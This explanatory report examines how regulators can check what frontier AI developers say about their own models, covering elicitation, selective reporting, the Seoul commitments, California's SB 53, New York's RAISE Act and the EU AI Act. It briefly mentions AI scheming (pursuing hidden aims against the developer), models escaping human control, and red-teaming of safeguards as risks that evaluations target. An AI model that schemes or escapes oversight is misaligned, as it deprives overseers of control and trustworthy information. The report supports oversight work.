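# How Regulators Can Check What AI Developers Report About Their Own Models

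## What AI developers report and why regulators depend on it

Companies that build advanced AI models usually test the models and judge the results themselves, then publish an account of their findings or send it to a public authority. Such an account is a *self-report*. Most rules for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models, depend on self-reports. These rules include the European Union's AI Act, the pledges developers made at a series of international AI summits, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law that counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Regulators working under these rules mostly read about tests that other people ran.

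A developer may tell an official that its new model's hacking ability is below the level at which it would take extra precautions. The supporting document may be long and technical. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models it released in May 2025, is more than 120 pages long. It covers many tests of hacking and AI research skill and includes about a page on assessments by third parties.

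The official still cannot check the statement, because the official does not have the model, or has it only as any paying customer does, with the safeguards switched on. The developer also keeps the versions that nobody tested and the test logs, which would show whether the model failed because a task was beyond it or because some software crashed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a developer rarely has a single model. It keeps copies from different stages of training, research models for its own use, preview versions for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They use the term *portfolio blindness* for the mistake of examining the most visible or best-behaved of these and assuming the result holds for all of the company's models.

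Regulators may also lack the staff to rerun developers' tests. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI, and its unit for overseeing frontier models had 36 staff as the office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers describe what they need to assess Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. At a minimum, they need an exact definition of the system, covering the model, the software around it, the tools it can use and the setting it runs in. They should also get the developer's own analysis of how the system could cause severe harm and, where possible, the chance to run evaluations themselves.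 An official who has only a published report gets only as much of this information as the developer included.

### From the training run to the regulator

The developer alone decides what to train and which versions to keep. Its staff then pick one or more versions for *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

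The score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra training or more attempts. If a model completes a certain attack in one attempt out of five, testers who allow it a single attempt will most likely record a failure, but those who allow ten independent attempts have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of seeing at least one success. The developer chooses the number of attempts.

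Most large developers have written a *safety framework* for deciding whether a score is worrying. This published policy names the risk levels the company watches for and the safeguards it will apply at each. Evaluations are a large part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, according to *Declare and Justify* (2024). The company writes the levels, its staff compare the scores with them, and its executives decide on release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests. A reader who sees only the final scores cannot tell how the model did in earlier rounds.

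Many developers publish a model with a *system card* (or model card), a document that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer decides what the card includes and in how much detail. This information reaches regulators last, and they are often the first people to handle it who do not answer to the company.

Outsiders sometimes take part earlier. An *independent evaluator* is an outside body that tests the model itself. An *auditor* is an outside body that checks the developer's claims, records and compliance against a standard, much as an accountant examines a firm's books, and may also run its own tests. Brundage and colleagues, who want developers to give auditors deep access to confidential material, concluded in January 2026 that audits in the full sense did not yet exist.

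Even when outsiders test a model, the developer tends to set the terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological skills, disclosed that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to the model Astra before release but received four. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, 20 or more are often necessary, NPR reported. In November 2026 OpenAI announced four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI will choose which staff members Apollo may speak with and can withhold information on grounds such as intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to discount the article's tone somewhat, but the article attributes these terms to Apollo's own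 announcement.

### Three kinds of claim

A self-report usually mixes claims about what the model can do, claims about how well its safeguards work, and claims that the developer followed its own procedure. Each kind of claim needs a different check.

"The model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon" is a claim about capability. A single success would refute it, but it is hard to establish because testers who fail, even many times, may have given up too soon. Checking it requires the model with its refusals and filters removed, and enough time and skill to elicit its capabilities thoroughly.

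A developer may instead concede the capability and claim that its filters block nearly every dangerous request. To check this, the evaluator needs the model with the same protections users encounter, and people skilled at *red-teaming*, or deliberately trying to defeat those protections. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves who copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without any filter. A developer that relies on safeguards therefore also relies on its computer security. Checking security controls may mean attacking the company's live systems and reading its internal security documents, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

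Some claims are about procedure, such as "we ran the tests that our framework requires, and the responsible executive approved the release". Regulators can check these claims without the model, using release checklists, dated decisions, records of the concerns that staff raised, and interviews to find out whether decisions were really made that way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* treats checking procedure and checking compliance with the law as separate jobs for outside assessors.

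The differences matter because support for one claim can easily be mistaken for support for another. A developer can keep every promise in a weak framework and still have a dangerous model, or skip a required test on a model that turns out to be harmless. The statement "we followed our framework and found no significant risk" contains two claims, and evidence that the developer followed its framework is not evidence that the risk is insignificant.

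### Why regulators accept self-reports

Regulators depend on developers' reports mainly because developers have much of the technical expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to verify. It presents the law as a response to the risk that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. A duty to report at least produces evidence for later rules. The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which drew on the regulation of consumer products and energy to recommend building on companies' expertise and having robust ways to verify their claims. Relying on self-reports uses that expertise but does not provide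 the verification.

Governments would struggle to replace the companies' testers. Hatheway (2026), a critic of the present arrangement, writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the private sector holds nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the developers. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS, says the AI Office is recruiting slowly, largely because EU pay scales cannot match private AI salaries. It also says supervising the most powerful models will probably require more than 150 staff.

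Regulators also have little time to test a model. Developers replace models within months and change the surrounding software even more often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An agency that did all the testing itself might well finish after customers had stopped using the product.

Some of the evidence also should not be published. A full account of how a model was tested for biological weapons knowledge would help someone who wanted to build such a weapon, and a precise description of a filter helps people get around it. Companies have trade secrets to protect as well. These reasons justify withholding material from the public, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold it from a regulator who can guarantee secrecy.

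Finally, outside testing costs money, while a report costs the developer comparatively little because most of the material already exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes this point about reports on models that companies use only in-house, though it does not study the costs. It also argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in self-reports, and that a report leaves a written record regulators can hold against the company if its claims later prove wrong. The EU can also fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

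However, developers have a conflict of interest because they earn money from releasing the models whose safety they report on. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early so that it can launch on time. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) is more critical, arguing that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch and that self-evaluation is structurally unable to ensure safety.

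That is not true of every developer. Anthropic once adopted stricter precautions, its AI Safety Level 3, even though tests had not clearly shown they were necessary. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found no strong evidence in existing tests that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but judged Anthropic's decision largely justified because the tests made the danger plausible.

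A written record discourages developers from lying much more than it discourages them from testing with little effort. A false figure in a signed report is a risk for the company because someone may later compare it with the logs. Stopping tests after a week, or trying one prompt where ten were possible, carries hardly any such risk.

### Four ways a report can mislead

The simplest way a report can fall short is by leaving something out. The developer may omit a whole category of risk, an internal version of the model, the number of attempts per task, or the name of the outside group that did the tests. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often lack details of method and sometimes do not name the evaluators they mention. An official can find many of these gaps with only the report and a list of what it should contain, so this check takes the least effort and is the natural one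 to do first.

Selective reporting is harder to spot because everything the developer includes may be accurate. Developers have reason to show their systems in a good light and may disclose selectively, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges while defending model cards. Suppose a model sits exactly on a danger threshold, so each noisy test run is equally likely to land above or below it. The probability that at least one of five runs lands below is 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97 per cent, so a developer who publishes only one of the five can nearly always choose a reassuring one. To detect this, the official needs logs of the runs, or at least a formal statement of how many took place.

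In other cases the test does not measure what the report claims. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that developers usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. Anthropic has conceded the general point, writing, "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," a passage Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Its example was a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a person in crisis who needed to be directed to help.

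Poor measurement can overstate a danger or hide it, and overstating it is no more informative than hiding it. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), better access for outside evaluators would reduce both errors. For some claims, better access may not be enough. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) gives SB 53 a red mark for the feasibility of verification in its table of laws and standards, because a developer can comply fully with the law while nobody can confirm the safety claims in its report.

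The remaining possibility is that a statement in the report is false. Omission, selection and poor measurement can all happen without dishonesty, when a team runs out of time, reports the run it trusts most, or borrows a standard test without checking what it measures. A false statement may be deliberate, but it may also be a mistake, such as a wrong figure in a table or a score from the wrong version of the model. Financial auditors separate error from fraud for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. They expect an audit of weeks or months to catch some honest mistakes but think it much less likely to catch deliberate deception. To detect deception, they propose audits with full access to the company's models and authority to investigate anything of concern, but they considered such audits technically and organisationally infeasible at the start of 2026.

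## Finding out what must be reported: summit pledges and California's SB 53

An official can call something missing from a self-report only if a law or a promise required it. The most widely signed promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges that the United Kingdom and South Korea announced when they hosted an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine are from the United States (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and one each from Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined in February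 2025, a few days before the next summit, in Paris. They were the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit. The companies also promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give examples of situations that would cross them. According to a note in the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A company would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

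The wording on outside testing is much looser. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations by independent evaluators or their home governments "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and in checking that the company follows its framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so. Companies promised to be transparent with the public except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, as appropriate.

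The text names nobody to receive the frameworks, compare them with the promises, or respond when a company misses the deadline. The host governments had some reason to expect that companies might not keep their promises. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to give access to their systems for testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

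### How the signatories performed

Outside groups have checked which signatories published the frameworks they promised. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as the six that had published none. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that failed to publish, including all three Chinese ones. That matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as having failed. These lists go out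 of date quickly. Nvidia is among the companies without a framework in an earlier copy of METR's list and among the twelve in the later one.

According to METR's review, nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. The frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia do not. Leaving them out does not automatically breach the Seoul text, which also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk or on the setting in which people use the model. Cohere's is the only framework with no conditions for halting either deployment or development, although the promise to stop in the extreme case is the plainest in the Seoul text.

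*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere's lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18. The criteria are strict, and SaferAI both developed them and did the scoring. The scores measure whether a commitment appears on paper, not whether the company honours it. A company that adopted the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent, so most could do better without inventing anything new.

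The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for an official than the low scores. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could fall together. Some revisions appear to have weakened earlier commitments without clear justification, even though the signatories promised in Seoul to explain changes to their approach publicly.

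### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over the pledges is about when a company must report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins", but published no model card with it. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", and that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch. Google had by then opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the missing card broke earlier promises.

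Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after release. On 28 April it replaced the card with a 17-page document that described specific evaluations and reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned external testers but did not name them.

On 29 August the activist group PauseAI published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). A spokesperson then told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received the model only after its public release.

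Google's delay is hard to call a clear breach of the Seoul commitments as worded. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did. They also promised to report capabilities and limitations publicly, but the text sets no deadline. They promised to explain the role of outsiders, but not to name them. The case for a breach is stronger under the pledges that Google and others had made at the White House in July 2023, which included reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. Still, the governments that announced the Seoul commitments could reasonably have expected safety information before the public got the model. To close the gap between the Seoul text and that expectation, the parliamentarians wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers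 and give the dates of their tests.

Other companies benefited from the same loose wording. OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days late. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul text defines frontier models by comparison with the most advanced ones, so a company that already sells a stronger model can claim that a new one falls outside the promise. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and still had no safety report for it at the end of August.

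### Later summits and the White House accord

The Paris summit in February 2025 was the deadline for the frameworks, but developers made no comparable new safety pledges there. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, Fortune (2026) reported, and to extend their testing to more languages. India's technology ministry presented the usage data as evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Safety was not a core theme of the summit, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Testing in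 more languages has some bearing on safety, since a filter that blocks a dangerous request in English may let it through in Bengali. But neither pledge specifies what companies should disclose about dangerous capabilities.

Meanwhile, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). The framework for these reviews was still unpublished on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it. Without the framework, the public could not know what a developer had agreed to hand over.

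On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page text commits each company to controls that monitor its models for hacking, biological and chemical threats during training and deployment, and to an internal team that checks whether the controls work. Each company will also engage an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

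The accord goes further than the Seoul text on outside checking because the companies commit to it, whereas in Seoul they promised only to explain whether they did it. But each company can choose its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. According to the published summaries of the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board committee. The summaries don't mention a copy for the government or the public, so an official might never learn what an audit covered or found.

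Breaching the accord has no legal consequences. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves". But the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work.

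Companies' conduct after the 2023 White House pledges gives some idea of what to expect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 signatories. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten averaged 40.7 per cent. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI belong to the forum. Nvidia was among the other ten, and xAI had not signed. The scores depend on what companies had made public, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score lower.

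### Who SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 turns several of the Seoul promises into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In its opening findings, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

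The law applies to a *frontier developer*, anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. At that scale, 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days (10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds). Later fine-tuning and other material modifications count toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

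This definition is firmer than the one the companies accepted in Seoul. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would fail under it, because a model's status does not depend on whether the company sells a better one. But the training total is the developer's own figure, and outsiders must either estimate it or trust the company. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

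The duties concern only *catastrophic risk*, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Information available elsewhere in much the same form does not count. A model that gave dangerous advice to thousands of people in separate conversations would probably fall outside the definition, since no single incident would be large enough.

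### The framework and the transparency report

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of third parties to assess risks, and the risks of models used in-house. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This requirement addresses the unexplained revisions that Stelling and colleagues noticed.

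The company still writes the content of its framework. The act does not set any threshold or require any particular test, and a company that describes its approach to using third parties need not use any. A company that breaks its framework violates the act, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. In February 2026, critics alleged that OpenAI had not followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The act gives companies an incentive to promise little, since vague commitments are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

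Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, this is a short document that gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information is enough.

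The deadline would have applied to a release like Gemini 2.5 Pro. The act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It exempts access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and a company could argue that an "experimental" release qualifies. That argument would be hard to sustain for a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. A company has more discretion in deciding when a modification is substantial, because its own framework sets the criteria.

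SB 53 gives an official looking for omissions a fairly short list to check. The act requires summaries but not the names of the evaluators, the number of attempts per task, the versions tested or the effort put into elicitation. A developer may lawfully report that no third-party evaluators took part. The act encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice. If a system card omits the number of attempts, the official can object that the result is hard to interpret, but can call the omission a breach only if the company had promised the figure in its framework.

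### Risks from internal use

A model that a company uses only in-house does not need a transparency report. For these models, a large frontier developer must instead send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure portal for submitting these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents.

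These summaries are confidential. The office may share them only with staff who have a specific need to know, and California's public records law does not apply to them. Secrecy is defensible for material that could help an attacker, but it prevents researchers and journalists from comparing the summaries with other evidence, as METR and SaferAI do with the published frameworks.

State officials have no clear instruction to make the comparison either. The office must review developers' incident reports, but the act only requires it to receive and protect the internal-use summaries. The office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' disclosures on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. An official who doubted a summary could struggle to get a second opinion from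 a better-equipped agency.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act does not entitle any official to see that text on request, but officials can compare the redactions with their justifications. For example, trade secrecy is a weak reason for removing the number of times a company ran a test.

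SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that broke the ban would face no fine under the act.

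The ban does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. The exception would protect a company that tested a model thoroughly for hacking ability, reported that it found none, and later learned that outsiders had drawn the ability out with a new technique. A company that sincerely believed its model was harmless after one careless afternoon of testing would have acted in good faith but would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

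Selective reporting could also fall under the ban. If a company ran a test five times and published only one reassuring result, the figure would be accurate but the statement would arguably be misleading. To bring that case, the state would have to know about the other four runs.

### What the state can and cannot demand

The public verification that Singer, Bateman and colleagues see in SB 53 consists of provisions for reviewing incident reports, legally protecting employees who disclose problems, and letting the Attorney General sue. The act does not give California the power to test a model, demand a developer's test logs, or order an audit.

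California's Government Code lets the Attorney General, as head of a state department, subpoena records in an investigation, and a lawsuit would open the company's files to pre-trial discovery. The Attorney General could obtain test logs either way if the company still had them, but SB 53 does not require it to keep any. The five-year rule covers only the unredacted versions of published documents. Neither subpoenas nor discovery would help an official who has a plausible report and no particular reason to doubt it.

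SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53, would have gone further. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they complied with the bill. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and reported any non-compliance. The developer would have published a redacted version of the report and given the Attorney General the full one on request. The auditor would have checked the company's conduct without certifying the model as safe, but the state could have compared the auditor's account with the developer's.

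Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of academics for advice, which led to the June 2025 report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues and its principle of "trust but verify". The report concluded that whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing are key instruments of transparency. The findings in SB 53 repeat this conclusion almost word for word but leave out third-party evaluations. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

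There was a practical case for leaving audits out, since Brundage and colleagues found that none in the full sense yet existed. Requiring companies to hire auditors does little good if no one is qualified or there is no agreed standard to apply. But companies have little reason to pay for auditors they don't have to hire, and a start date of 2030 would have left more than four years to build the profession. Legislators have since returned to outside auditing, with SB 813 and AB 1405 in California and SB 315 in Illinois. Until such a law takes effect, the state can punish a false report under SB 53 but has few means of discovering one.

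### New York and the federal objection

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the requirement to publish a framework. Like SB 53, it does not require independent audits. The main difference for checking is that New York is creating an office for large frontier developers within its Department of Financial Services, which is used to supervising companies, while California sends its reports to an agency whose main work is disaster response. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

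The federal government has objected to state laws of this kind. In an executive order of December 2025, Trump argued that a patchwork of fifty regimes makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws regulate business outside the state. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House has also proposed a national policy framework, which was not law on 1 July, the date of the archived copy used for AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

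The states reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws. In May 2025 forty attorneys general from both parties used this argument against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, and the Senate struck out the ban by 99 votes to 1 that July. The patchwork complaint is also weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act than against state AI law in general, because the two acts require similar documents from the same few companies, none of them a start-up. The complaint would become stronger if more states passed similar laws with different definitions and deadlines.

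SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard for reporting incidents. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must keep reporting to California unless Congress or a court decides otherwise.

The duties under these pledges and laws, with the vetoed audit clause for comparison, are as follows.

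| Document | Recipient | Deadline | Who may verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (Seoul commitments) | The public | Paris summit, February 2025 | Nobody appointed; outsiders can read it |
| Account of risk assessments and outside involvement (Seoul commitments) | The public, with more detail for home governments "as appropriate" | None | Nobody appointed |
| Reports of the internal team and external auditor (White House accord) | A committee of the company's board | None in the published summaries | An auditor or evaluator that the company engages |
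| Safety framework (SB 53) | The public | In force since 1 January 2026; yearly review; material changes within 30 days | The Attorney General, by investigation and lawsuit |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | The public | Before or at deployment | The Attorney General, by investigation and lawsuit |
| Summary of risk from internal use (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | No duty on the office to review it; the Attorney General can sue |
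| Critical safety incident report (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The office must review it; the Attorney General can sue |
| Safety framework and incident reports (RAISE Act) | The public for frameworks; the state for incidents | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General |
| Audit report (SB 1047, vetoed) | The public, redacted; the Attorney General, in full on request | Yearly from 2026 | Independent auditor with access to unredacted material |

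## Finding out what must be reported: the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers than California has under SB 53. The Commission can demand a developer's records and test its models. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also send the AI Office their risk assessments around the time a model goes on sale, even if no one has raised concerns.

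### Duties for every model and for the most capable

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to any *provider* that places such a model on the EU market, usually the developer. *Article 53* of the Act sets four duties. A provider must keep technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. It must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

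Only the training summary has to be public. Providers give the technical documentation, whose minimum contents are listed in Annex XI of the Act, to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation or the information for other companies unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

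The Code's Transparency chapter provides a standard form for the required documentation. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, the form covers the licence, the model's name and release date, its architecture and size, its intended uses, the training method, the datasets, and the energy and computing power used. That list doesn't include test results, which Article 53 requires, so a reviewer who asks only for the form may have to request the results separately.

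Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most powerful capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The cluster that would need 116 days to reach SB 53's threshold would pass the EU's in under 12. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

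The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, lists the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and the hardware that holds it, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

The only things these rules require a provider to send the AI Office unprompted are incident reports and a notice that a model has met the threshold. The Code's signatories promise to send more without being asked. A reviewer should also check the model's release date, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

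### The safety framework

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers systemic risk. A signatory must approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model meets the threshold, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. A company that used all the time allowed would deliver its framework a week before release.

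SB 53 lets a company describe its approach in its own terms, but the Code specifies more of the content. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards it would need at each level. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. A reviewer can later compare that forecast with what happened.

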